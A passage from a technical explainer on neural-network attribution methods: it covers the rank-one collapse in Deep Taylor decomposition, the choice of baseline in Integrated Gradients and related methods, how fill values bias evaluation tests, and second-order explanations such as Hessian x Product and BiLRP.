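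For example, suppose that each layer has two neurons. The first upper neuron gives 80% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 20% to the second. The second upper neuron gives 30% to the first and 70% to the second. If every layer works like this, the share of the relevance that reaches the first input feature is:

| Number of layers | All relevance starts at the first neuron | All relevance starts at the second neuron |
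|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 2 | 70% | 45% |
| 5 | 61.3% | 58.1% |
| 10 | 60.04% | 59.94% |

After ten layers, the choice of starting neuron has almost no effect on the pattern of relevance. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one another has *rank one* and can produce only one pattern, scaled up or down. Software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, which removes the difference in scale. If the two starting neurons stood for "cat" and "dog", a user would see the same heatmap for both.

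DTD was designed to satisfy both conservation and positivity. When every neuron satisfies them, its shares are the weights of an average, and this averaging erases the information from above. Rules that allow negative shares can avoid this loss. If the two columns were (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the gap between them would triple at every layer. That preserves the difference between classes, but it can also magnify small, meaningless differences, which probably contributes to the noisy heatmaps of LRP-0.

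Sixt and Landgraf trace the positive matrices to the choice of root point. The $z^+$-rule finds its root point by changing only the inputs with positive weights, so all of its relevance shares are non-negative. Because the theory permits so many root points, including this one, nothing in it indicated that the resulting explanation might not depend on the class.

### The dispute over CLEVR-XAI

A benchmark published in 2022 seemed to contradict this result. Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek built CLEVR-XAI from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions about their objects. Since the position of every object is known, they could check whether a heatmap highlights the object the question is about. Heatmaps from LRP-α1β0, which is equivalent to the $z^+$-rule, were particularly accurate. Arras, Osman and Samek suggested that the convergence to rank one might matter mainly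 in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup and trained the same type of network, a relation network, which compares pairs of locations in an image. It answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, against 93.3% in the original study. In 1,000 cases, they compared the LRP-α1β0 heatmap for the correct answer with one for an incorrect answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with one for a different question.

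Changing the question made the heatmaps highlight other parts of the scene, while changing the answer made no visible difference. About ten times as many pixels changed by close to the maximum possible amount when the question changed as when the answer did.

The network's design explains how a heatmap can depend on the question but not on the answer being explained. The network first reduces the image to an 8 × 8 grid of 64 locations, then forms all 64 × 64 pairs of locations and attaches an encoding of the question to each pair. Because the network learns to process images and questions together, a location that fits the question produces stronger activations in the next layers. The $z^+$-rule divides relevance according to these activations, so the heatmap highlights the right object whichever answer the user wants explained.

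Both findings can therefore be true. The heatmaps locate the object in question but don't show why the network preferred one answer to another, and the benchmark measures only whether they locate the object. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone altered the final layers so that the network answered "sphere" instead of "cube", the explanation would stay the same.

### Fitting the rules to the network

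Researchers working on LRP had noticed the problem too. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon, Samek and Müller recommend using few fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole layer below, because the relevance can otherwise lose its connection to the predicted concept. A later remedy is to combine rules. LRP-Composite, for example, uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the $z^+$-rule in the convolutional layers, and its heatmaps do change when the user asks about a different class.

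Sixt and Landgraf accept that this is an improvement but argue that it depends on a special property of convolutional networks. Convolutional layers mix information mostly between nearby locations, so relevance that enters at the top left of the grid tends to stay near the top left of the image. LRP-0 therefore determines how much relevance each location gets, and the $z^+$-rule spreads that amount over a fixed local pattern. If the last convolutional layer has an 8 × 8 grid, changing the class can scale the relevance of each of the 64 patches, but it can't change the pattern inside a patch. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, each patch is roughly 28 × 28 pixels. That may be enough to separate a cat from a dog beside it, but it is much less useful for showing which details of an animal's face made the network predict one breed over another.

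No derivation favours one combination of rules over another, either. LRP's developers recommend inspecting the properties of each layer and asking the user what kind of explanation is easiest to understand. Sixt and Landgraf object that this leaves the choice of root entirely to the user. The advice is sensible for designing a display, but if users choose the rules because the heatmaps look right, their appearance can no longer count as evidence that the rules are right.

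A better defence is to drop the appeal to Taylor's theorem and judge the rules by what they predict, as in the earlier experiments that removed or replaced tokens. A rule can do well in such a test even if its derivation is faulty. Users then need to test it on each new type of network, because the derivation doesn't guarantee that it will work there.

Passing the parameter-reset test is weak evidence for a method, because fresh random noise would also change completely after a reset without explaining anything. A method with noisy heatmaps may also have an unfair advantage when researchers compare how much the heatmaps change. Failing the test is still a serious problem when the user wants to know why the network chose one class rather than another.

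Sixt and Landgraf see no way to repair DTD and recommend other approaches, such as measuring which information one can delete without changing the output or generating an image that the network would assign to another class. In a thesis, Sixt (2024) again concludes that DTD is either under-constrained or the same as Gradient × Input.

### Learning the roots

Others have kept the framework but changed how it finds the roots. Universal root inference, presented at ACM Multimedia in 2024, learns them by gradient descent under constraints.

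For a single ReLU neuron, the root that the search finds depends almost entirely on the constraints. If we start from the neuron's actual inputs and use unconstrained gradient descent to reduce the square of its output, every step runs along the weight vector $w$. The search therefore ends at the nearest root, which is the one the $w^2$-rule uses. In the example $x_1 + 3x_2$, this root gave 90% of the relevance to a feature that never varied in the data. A constraint could keep the root inside the linear region of the relevance function, as the first proposition requires, but that region generally still contains many candidates. Choosing among them requires information that Taylor's theorem doesn't supply, such as which combinations of activations occur in real data.

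## Replacing the single point with a path or a sample

A single expansion point determines both the slopes and the differences they multiply, which are measured between the input and that point. Integrated Gradients (IG) still measures the differences from a reference point, but it averages the slopes along the straight line between the reference and the input. Other methods average over many expansion points, so no single point determines the result.

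### Integrated Gradients

For a reference point $\tilde{x}$, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan define the relevance of feature $i$ as

$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha\,(x - \tilde{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope for feature $i$ along the straight line from the reference ($\alpha = 0$) to the input ($\alpha = 1$).

We can see why this conserves the output by cutting the line into many short steps and making a first-order Taylor expansion at the start of each. Each expansion estimates how much the output changes over its step, and the estimates add up to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$, with an error that vanishes as the steps get shorter. The relevances therefore add up to this difference for any reference, and to the whole output if the reference is a root.

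In the two-kink example, $\max(0, x-1) + \max(0, x-3)$, the output at $x = 5$ was 6, and a single expansion around the root 0 explained none of it. On the line from 0 to 5, the slope is 0 for one fifth of the way, 1 for two fifths and 2 for two fifths. The average slope is 1.2, and multiplying it by the difference of 5 between input and root gives 6. Starting from the root 1, the average slope is 1.5 and the difference is 4, so the product is again 6. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), IG from (0, 0) gives each feature one half, although both slopes at (0, 0) are zero.

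Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend checking that the relevances add up to the difference in output and using more steps if they don't. Their translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

Conservation still does not determine how to divide the output between features. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), IG from (0, 0) attributes the whole output to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is the smaller feature all along the line. An older method from economics changes one feature at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results, which gives each feature one half. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally, but Sundararajan, Taly and Yan concede that preferring one of these two answers is somewhat subjective.

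### What the path leaves unchanged

The factor $x_i - \tilde{x}_i$ is the same as in a single expansion, so a pixel with the same value in the input and the reference gets no relevance, however steep the slopes are. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this for Inception V4, an image network. With a black reference, the black parts of a killer whale received no relevance, and choosing another colour only moved the problem to objects of that colour. In the paper's hypothetical medical model, a blood sugar reading of 0 would get no relevance with an all-zero reference, even though such a reading would be fatal.

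An adversarial reference point also leaves its pattern in the heatmap, which is why Sundararajan, Taly and Yan warned against such references. The line from the reference to the input is then very short, and each pixel's relevance is the small difference between its two values multiplied by the average slope along the line. A linear function has the same slopes everywhere, so IG returns exactly the earlier result. In the example $x_1 + 3x_2$, IG from the nearest root still assigns 90% of the score to the feature that never varies. IG removes the Taylor residual, but that residual is already zero when the adversarial root point lies in the input's own linear region.

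The line can also pass through images unlike those the network was trained on. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the score for the correct class rose soon after the line left the black image and then flattened, so most of the relevance came from very dark copies of the photograph.

### Standard references and their idea of absence

A reference is supposed to show what the input would look like without the evidence. Sturmfels and colleagues compare several candidates, each with its own idea of what a missing pixel looks like:

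| Reference | A pixel counts as missing when it has | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One colour, such as black | that colour | objects of that colour get no relevance |
| Maximum distance | the permitted value furthest from its own | the reference still contains much information about the input |
| Blurred copy | the average value of its surroundings | edges and fine detail get too much relevance |
| Uniform noise | a random value | some pixels match the noise by chance and get no relevance |
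| Gaussian noise added to the input | its own value plus a random error | chance matches, as with uniform noise |

The maximum-distance reference solves the problem of the black whale by making every pixel differ from the input. But it replaces dark pixels with white and light pixels with black, so the whale's outline remains visible. The blurred copy is closest to the cartoon of the blurred building, but it also blurs the trees. Subtracting it from the input would mostly cancel a smooth sky but leave differences at the leaves and branches.

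### References drawn from the data

Averaging over many noise images removes the chance matches. *Expected Gradients* does the same with real data. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draw each reference $\tilde{x}$ at random from a dataset $D$ and pick a random point on the line from it to the input:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha\,(x - \tilde{x})\big)}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

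An absent pixel is now one that could have any value it has in other images. The relevances add up to the output minus the average output over the dataset. For a "building" score that is zero on most photographs, this difference is nearly the whole output. In ImageNet photographs, Erion and colleagues used 200 references to highlight black pixels that IG with a black reference missed.

The method also gives the right answer for $x_1 + 3x_2$ when $x_2$ never varies. Every reference then has the same $x_2$ as the input, so $x_2$ gets no relevance whether its constant value is 0 or 0.5, whereas the $z^+$-rule failed at 0.5.

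Averaging over references doesn't remove the blind spot completely. If the function is linear with weights $w$, the formula reduces to $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and its average in the data. A pixel with the average value gets zero attribution, just as a black pixel does with a black reference. In a deep network, the slopes differ from one reference to the next, so the differences need not cancel.

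*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that Expected Gradients often gives too much relevance to irrelevant background. This is plausible, because a randomly chosen reference photograph differs from the input in its background as much as in its object. Another way to use the data is to choose references so that their difference from the input follows the data manifold.

### SmoothTaylor: many points near the input

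Instead of following a path, *SmoothTaylor* averages ordinary first-order expansions over many points close to the input. Goh and colleagues introduced it in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*. They add Gaussian noise to the input $N$ times, which gives the points $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(N)}$, and average the relevance formula over these points:

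$$R_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\nabla f(z^{(n)})\big]_i \cdot \big(x_i - z^{(n)}_i\big)$$

The noise has to be weak enough for the expansions to be accurate, but strong enough to move the points into many different linear regions, so that the shattered gradients average out. A pixel that is "absent" in this sense only has a slightly wrong value.

Goh and colleagues call the points $z$ roots, but they choose them so that the score there is close to $f(x)$, not to zero. Almost all of the output then stays in the zero-order term, as it did in sensitivity analysis. In the two-kink example with a noise level of 0.5, practically every point sampled around $x = 5$ lies above 3, where the slope is 2. The differences $x - z$ are positive as often as negative, so SmoothTaylor's first-order terms average to zero, although the output is 6. In general, the expected relevance of a feature is $-\sigma^2$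 times the average second derivative of the score with respect to that feature, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. This follows from Stein's lemma.

Goh and colleagues compared the method with IG on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks. Their main test was *pixel-flipping*, which destroys the most relevant parts of an image first and records how fast the score falls. They replaced up to 30 squares of 15 × 15 pixels with uniform noise, about 13% of the image. The numbers below are areas under the score curve, so lower is better.

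| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| IG, black reference | 23.63 | 22.87 |
| IG, one noise image | 21.51 | 21.05 |
| IG, average over 20 noise images | 21.43 | 21.02 |
| SmoothTaylor, nine fixed settings | 21.13–21.39 | 20.78–21.37 |
| SmoothTaylor, noise level adjusted to each image | 19.55 | 19.30 |

SmoothTaylor clearly beat IG with a black reference, but replacing the black reference with a single noise image gave IG most of that improvement. On ResNet-152, SmoothTaylor at the strongest of the three fixed noise levels did worse than IG with the noise image. The large gain in the last row is weak evidence, because the algorithm chose each image's noise level by minimising the same score the table reports. SmoothTaylor's heatmaps were smoother than IG's at every fixed setting in the table. Extreme noise levels failed as expected, scoring 23.45 at a level of 0.0001 and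 23.54 at a level of 2 on DenseNet-121.

### A reference on the decision boundary

*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) returns to a single reference point and sets three conditions for it. The point should lie on the decision boundary, it should lie within the distribution of the data, and it should be the closest such point to the input. Absence of evidence thus means that a two-class network gives each class a probability of 50%. Choosing the closest point also guarantees that the line to the input doesn't cross the boundary a second time. A second crossing would mix in slopes from an unrelated part of the boundary.

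Without the condition about the data, this would be the nearest-root problem again. Their algorithm enforces it through the way it searches:

1. Start at the input and compute the class probabilities.
2. Pick a random training example from the class that currently has the lower probability.
3. Move towards that example, by a larger step the further the probability is from 50%.
4. Repeat until the probability is 50%.

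Repeating this search many times gives a set of boundary points, and the user picks the one closest to the input. The search never follows the network's gradient, and every point it visits is a weighted average of the input and training examples, so it can't build up the faint noise that an adversarial attack adds. But the average of two photographs looks like a double exposure, so the search may still leave the data manifold.

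The experiments used four synthetic datasets: two with two features, one with three, and one of 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of the 5,290 features were informative. The boundary points agreed with those from established tools for mapping decision boundaries. With the closest boundary point as the reference, all IG relevances in the examples were positive, whereas a distant one produced mixed signs. Morasso and colleagues value this because it would let a doctor read the sign of a relevance directly. Positive signs alone are weak evidence, though, because a useless heatmap can also have them. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only IG and only synthetic data, so the method remains untested on photographs, for which adversarial inputs are the main difficulty.

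### FRInGe: a reference prediction

In Tan (2022), *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, the reference is chosen for the uncertainty of the network's prediction. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, build on this idea and specify only the prediction: equal probability for all classes. The image that goes with it is whatever the search finds:

1. Compute the network's class probabilities for the input.
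2. Draw the shortest path from these probabilities to the uniform prediction, using the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and mark waypoints on it.
3. Change the image in small steps so that its prediction follows the waypoints.
4. Add up the gradient of the class score times the change in the image over all the steps, and reverse the sign so that the result runs from the final image to the input.

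A uniform prediction does not require the object to be gone, so this search can go wrong in the same way as a search for the nearest root. Martino and Tschiatschek therefore penalise speckled changes and speckled images. When they removed both penalties in an example on ResNet-18, the prediction changed substantially while the image still looked almost the same. That is direct evidence, on a network for photographs, that an unconstrained search for a reference can end at an adversarial input. Over the whole experiment, the version with both penalties also scored better. In the insertion test, which restores pixels to a blurred image in order of relevance, it raised the score from 0.35 to 0.49 on ResNet-18 and from 0.40 to 0.58 on ResNet-50. (They tuned the two versions separately, so the penalties may not account for the entire difference.)

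The search often stops short of its target. On a scale where 0 is a uniform prediction and 6.9 is complete certainty about one of 1,000 classes, the final images for ResNet-50 averaged 2.4 without a limit on step length. Adding the limit tends to leave them further from the target. The relevances should add up to the difference in score between the input and the final image, but with the limit, their sum was off by an average of 42% on ResNet-50. On ResNet-18 the error was only 1%.

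Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on 1,001 ImageNet photographs and six networks. Besides the insertion test, they used a deletion test, which replaces the most relevant pixels with blurred ones, and a variant of each that also checks whether a pixel's share of the relevance matches its effect on the prediction. These are some of the results for ResNet-50:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion with matching shares (higher is better) |
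|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.481 | 0.226 | 0.516 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.482 | 0.205 | 0.507 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 0.582 | 0.144 | 0.562 |
| BlurIG (path of increasingly blurred copies) | 0.621 | 0.128 | 0.619 |
| FRInGe | 0.581 | 0.161 | 0.648 |

FRInGe had the best average in the last column on five of the six networks, while BlurIG scored best on the plain insertion and deletion tests on all six. Expected Gradients hardly improved on IG. Martino and Tschiatschek had tuned FRInGe on some of the photographs used in the comparison. FRInGe also took 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps, up to about five minutes per image.

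They suggest that BlurIG may be ahead partly because the test removes pixels by blurring them, and BlurIG explains an image by comparing it with blurred copies.

### Tests that contain a reference of their own

An image network needs a value for every pixel, so a pixel-flipping test has to fill in a value for each pixel it removes. That value is a reference point. Tan reports that Bach and colleagues replaced each pixel with its opposite value, and that a later test used random values.

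For a linear function, we can calculate what this choice does. Replacing feature $i$ with a fill value $c_i$ lowers the score by

$$w_i\,(x_i - c_i)$$

which is exactly the relevance of that feature when the reference point is $c$. The explanation that uses the fill value as its reference therefore puts the features in the best possible order, and wins.

The function $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ has a score of 5 at (1, 2). If the fill value is 0, removing $x_1$ lowers the score by 3 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 2, so a good explanation ranks $x_1$ first. If the fill value is 1, removing $x_1$ changes nothing and removing $x_2$ lowers the score by 1, so a good explanation ranks $x_2$ first.

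Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, Gradient × Input and IG are among the optimal methods for the deletion test when the fill value is zero. If the test adds uniform noise to the pixels instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal for these models, because the size of the expected change then depends only on the weight. They also ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 with over 15 attribution methods and more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and found that the ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill value.

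This weakens the SmoothTaylor comparison, where the largest improvement came from replacing a black reference with uniform noise, and the test also filled in uniform noise. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, got the opposite result. They scored IG on 2,500 ImageNet photographs by the difference between insertion and deletion results, where higher is better. On ResNet-50, a black reference scored 0.37, Gaussian noise 0.30, and the average colour of the image 0.47, while Expected Gradients scored 0.40. The order was the same on two other networks. The two studies disagree even on DenseNet-121, the only network they both tested. They used different kinds of noise as well as different tests, so the fill value may not fully explain the disagreement.

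The insertion test's ranking changed much less across 11 fill values than the deletion test's, but Picard and colleagues attribute this stability to a flaw rather than to greater reliability. The insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill, and 80% of a method's score comes from images that are still far from the data. The highest scores go to methods that quickly make the image look normal to the network, whatever the fill was. In the deletion test, 80% of the score comes from images that are still fairly close to the data.

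The usual fill values that remove information well produce unnatural images, and those that keep the image natural leave information behind. With most of them, the network still confidently predicts a class when the fill covers the whole image. Picard and colleagues propose a fill image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer is inactive, which improves the trade-off. Like FRInGe, this defines absence by the network's response, and a method that uses the same reference could again have an advantage.

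Sundararajan, Taly and Yan foresaw part of this in 2017. They noted that a score might fall because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data, and they found no test that could separate this effect from errors in the model or the explanation. They relied instead on axioms such as conservation. Those axioms help to choose between methods, but IG satisfies them for every reference point, so they can't be used to choose the reference point itself. A test can help with that choice if researchers repeat it with several fill values, especially ones that none of the competing methods uses as its reference.

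## Reference points in Hessian explanations

All the methods so far give each feature its own number, even when the output depends on how features combine. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a language model, rates it as positive with 98.2% confidence. The word "bad" is negative by itself, but its combination with "not" counts towards a positive rating. A simpler network that mostly misses this combination rates the sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence. One number per word wouldn't show which words DistilBERT had combined.

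Each second-order term of a Taylor expansion belongs to a pair of features. A Hessian explanation reports these terms as the joint relevance, or *interaction*, of each pair. How much of the output they contain depends on the reference point.

### One product, five references

Suppose that someone works 2 hours for 3 euros an hour. The pay is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 = 6$. Around a point $(a, b)$, the second-order expansion is

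$$x_1 x_2 = ab + b\,(x_1 - a) + a\,(x_2 - b) + (x_1 - a)(x_2 - b)$$

which is exact for every choice of $a$ and $b$. The last term is the interaction. (The Hessian has two entries for the pair, $H_{12}$ and $H_{21}$, and each contributes half of it.)

| Expansion point | Zero-order term | Hours ($x_1$) | Wage ($x_2$) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
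| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The pay comes entirely from hours and wage jointly if the reference point is no hours and no wage, but entirely from the wage if it is two unpaid hours. Both attributions are correct, and no residual helps us choose between them. The Hessian doesn't help either, because $H_{12}$ is 1 everywhere and only the differences that multiply it change with the reference point.

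The first four points in the table are roots. The nearest root to (2, 3) is (0, 3), at a distance of 2, so choosing the nearest root would give an explanation with no interaction, even though the function is just a product.

### Dividing an interaction among single features

A first-order heatmap scores only single features, so it has to divide an interaction among them or leave it out. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, compare how different methods do this. They expand the model around a reference point and group the terms by the features they contain. The terms that contain only one feature make up that feature's *independent effect*, and the terms that contain exactly the features in a larger set make up that set's *interaction effect*.

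They prove that the interaction effect equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that we can calculate without any derivatives. For two features and the reference $(a, b)$, it is

$$f(x_1, x_2) - f(x_1, b) - f(a, x_2) + f(a, b)$$

In the pay example with the reference (1, 1), this is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, as in the table.

According to Deng and colleagues, all fourteen methods give each feature a weighted sum of such effects, and the methods differ in the weights. Take $x_1^2 x_2$ at (2, 3). With the reference (0, 0), the output of 12 is a single interaction effect:

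| Method | How it divides the effect | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | equally | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | in proportion to the exponents | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Occlusion (resets one feature at a time to its reference value) | all of it to each feature involved | 12 | 12 | 24 |

Deng and colleagues propose that a method should assign each independent effect entirely to its own feature, assign interaction effects only to the features involved, and assign each interaction effect exactly once. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients meet all three conditions. Occlusion assigns the same effect twice, and Deep Taylor decomposition can assign part of an interaction effect to features not involved in it.

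These conditions apply only once the user has chosen a reference. If we replace (0, 0) with the root (2, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all 12 to $x_2$ and still satisfies the conditions. Deng and colleagues also required an unbiased reference in their 2020 framework, but the three newer conditions concern only how the total is divided among the inputs.

### Hessian × Product

Interactions matter most when a model compares two inputs. An image search, for example, might run two pictures through the same network $\phi$, which turns each into a list of $h$ numbers called an embedding, and use the dot product of the embeddings as a similarity score:

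$$y(x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$$

If two pictures $x$ and $x'$ both contain an eye, the eyes make them similar only as a pair, so it is natural to explain the similarity score by pairs of features, one from each picture. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, derive such an explanation from a second-order Taylor expansion.

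Eberle and colleagues assume that $\phi$ is positively homogeneous, meaning that $\phi(tx) = t\,\phi(x)$ for positive $t$. ReLU networks without biases have this property, which, as described earlier, gives Gradient × Input a suitable root near the origin. They also expand near the origin, at $(\varepsilon x, \varepsilon x')$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number.

The zero-order term is $\varepsilon^2 y$ because it contains two embeddings, each shrunk by the factor $\varepsilon$. In the first-order terms for $x$, only $\phi(x)$ is differentiated. Its gradient doesn't shrink, because it is the same everywhere on the ray from the origin to $x$, but the other embedding does. These terms therefore add up to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,y$, as do the terms for $x'$. In the interaction terms, both embeddings are differentiated, so only the differences $(1-\varepsilon)x$ and $(1-\varepsilon)x'$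 shrink, and the terms add up to $(1-\varepsilon)^2 y$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the constant contains 0.01% of the score, the first-order terms 1.98% and the interactions 98.01%. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the interactions account for everything:

$$R_{ii'} = x_i\, x'_{i'}\, [\nabla^2 y(x, x')]_{ii'}$$

Eberle and colleagues call this method Hessian × Product. We can compute it without the full Hessian by applying Gradient × Input to each embedding dimension of each picture, multiplying the two results for every pair of features, and summing over the $h$ dimensions.

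That shortcut also brings in the noise of Gradient × Input, and multiplying two noisy heatmaps makes the noise worse. Suppose the embedding is a single number, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, and we compare (1.01, 1) with (1, 1.01). Hessian × Product gives the whole score to one of the four possible pairs, the first feature of the first input and the second feature of the second. Lowering the larger feature of either input by 0.02 would move the whole score to another pair. In deep networks, where gradients shatter, such jumps can happen in every embedding dimension.

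The derivation also needs the embedding to be zero at the origin, which is generally not the case in a network with biases. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023), which explains similarity scores between texts, instead requires a reference input $r$ whose similarity to every other input is zero. The three terms in the Harsanyi formula that contain a reference value are then zero, so the pairs account for the whole score. An ordinary text model may have no such input. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), the exact version requires fine-tuning the model, while an approximate version works without fine-tuning and correlates sufficiently with the exact one. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) extends the method to models that compare an image with a caption, using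 a separate reference for each.

### BiLRP: a root for every pair of neurons

To reduce the noise, Eberle and colleagues developed BiLRP, which applies deep Taylor decomposition to pairs of neurons. Take a neuron $k$ in the network's pass over $x$ and a neuron $k'$ in its pass over $x'$. The relevance model for the pair is a constant times the product of their activations:

$$R_{kk'} \approx c_{kk'}\, a_k\, a_{k'}$$

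This has the same form as the pay example, so the choice of root matters in the same way. If only one of the two activations were zero at the root, first-order terms would remain. Eberle and colleagues choose a root where both activations reach zero, just on the active side of the two kinks, so all the relevance goes to pairs of neurons in the layer below.

Many points satisfy this condition. To pick one, they search the plane

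$$\tilde{a}_j = a_j - t\,a_j\,(1 + \gamma\,1_{w_{jk}>0}), \qquad \tilde{a}_{j'} = a_{j'} - t'\,a_{j'}\,(1 + \gamma\,1_{w_{j'k'}>0})$$

where $1_{w>0}$ equals 1 for a positive weight and 0 otherwise. The step length $t$ switches off neuron $k$, and $t'$ switches off neuron $k'$. In each of the two passes, the search direction is that of the γ-rule. The share of the lower pair $(j, j')$ is then proportional to

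$$a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+) \cdot a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k'} + \gamma w_{j'k'}^+)$$

A layer with 10,000 neurons in each pass has 100 million pairs, which is too many to handle directly. But every share is a product of two ordinary γ-rule shares, so BiLRP can run ordinary LRP once per embedding dimension for each input, then multiply the resulting heatmaps and add up the products. For VGG-16 and images of 128 × 128 pixels, Eberle and colleagues used an embedding with 8,192 dimensions. They added a random projection down to 100 dimensions, which reduces the work to 200 LRP passes.

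If $\gamma$ is zero, BiLRP gives the same result as Hessian × Product. To see what a larger $\gamma$ does, suppose the embedding is the earlier neuron with weights (1, −1) and both inputs are (2, 1). The score is then 1.

| | Pair of first features | Each mixed pair | Pair of second features |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (Hessian × Product) | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| γ = 1 | 1.78 | −0.44 | 0.11 |

Both rows add up to 1, counting the mixed pair twice. With $\gamma = 0$, the positive relevances total 5 and the negative ones total −4, so they nearly cancel. With $\gamma = 1$, the totals are only 1.89 and −0.89.

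Since BiLRP consists of ordinary LRP passes and also treats $c_{kk'}$ as constant, Sixt and Landgraf's objections to the layer-wise roots apply to it too.

### A test with known answers

Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a task with a known correct explanation. They wrote a program that counts the matches between two random sequences of six digits, so each match adds one point to the score. Then they trained a network to give the same scores. It represents each digit by ten numbers and has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and a 50-dimensional embedding. After 10,000 training steps, its mean squared error was 0.001.

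They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect fit, to compare each method's 6 × 6 table of digit pairs with the true matches. The squared product of the two feature values did poorly because it doesn't depend on the network, and the squared Hessian entry did no better. Hessian × Product did much better but added spurious negative relevances. BiLRP with $\gamma = 0.09$ removed most of these and fitted best.

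This is good evidence for using interaction terms, but weaker evidence for BiLRP over Hessian × Product. Hessian × Product is BiLRP with $\gamma = 0$, so BiLRP with the best $\gamma$ for this task was almost bound to do at least as well. The network and the program also agree only on digit sequences. Training doesn't constrain the network's slopes between these isolated points, so some of the "spurious" negative relevances may correctly describe the network. Finally, the test credits each match to a pair, which presupposes a reference with no digits on either side, much like the one at (0, 0) in the pay example.

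On real images, BiLRP revealed reasons for similarity that a user might not expect. Eberle and colleagues used it to examine why VGG-16 gave a high similarity to neighbouring video frames of a soccer player taking a corner kick. BiLRP assigned a sizable part of the relevance to the corner flag, which doesn't move.

### Why ReLU networks have no Hessian to report

The Hessian can explain a similarity score from a ReLU network because the score is a dot product between the outputs of two separate passes. The method fails for an ordinary classifier, which has only one pass. The class score is piecewise linear in the input, so its Hessian is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it doesn't exist.

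Features in such a network can still act jointly. The neuron $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 0 if either feature is then set to zero. Relative to (0, 0), the Harsanyi dividend is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the whole output is an interaction. The Hessian at (1, 1) is zero because all the curvature is on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. Researchers have tried several ways to recover this curvature.

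**Smooth activations.** Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The network doesn't need retraining. For the neuron above, the Hessian entry $H_{12}$ at (1, 1) is then 0.20 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.0005 with $\beta = 10$. The size of the interaction therefore depends on the user's choice of $\beta$ as well as the choice of reference.

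Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, in *SmoothHess*, leave the network as it is and smooth its output instead. They average the network over Gaussian noise around the input and take the Hessian of that average. Averaging the Hessians themselves would give zero, but Stein's lemma allows them to estimate the result from gradients:

$$H \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \Sigma^{-1}\,\delta_s\, \nabla f(x + \delta_s)^\top$$

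where $\delta_s$ is a random noise vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. They tested this on a network that had memorised the product $x_1 x_2$ times 5, 3, 12 or −10, depending on the quadrant. At the origin, the average of these interactions is 2.5. SmoothHess came close to 2.5 at nearly every noise level, while softplus did so only briefly as $\beta$ varied.

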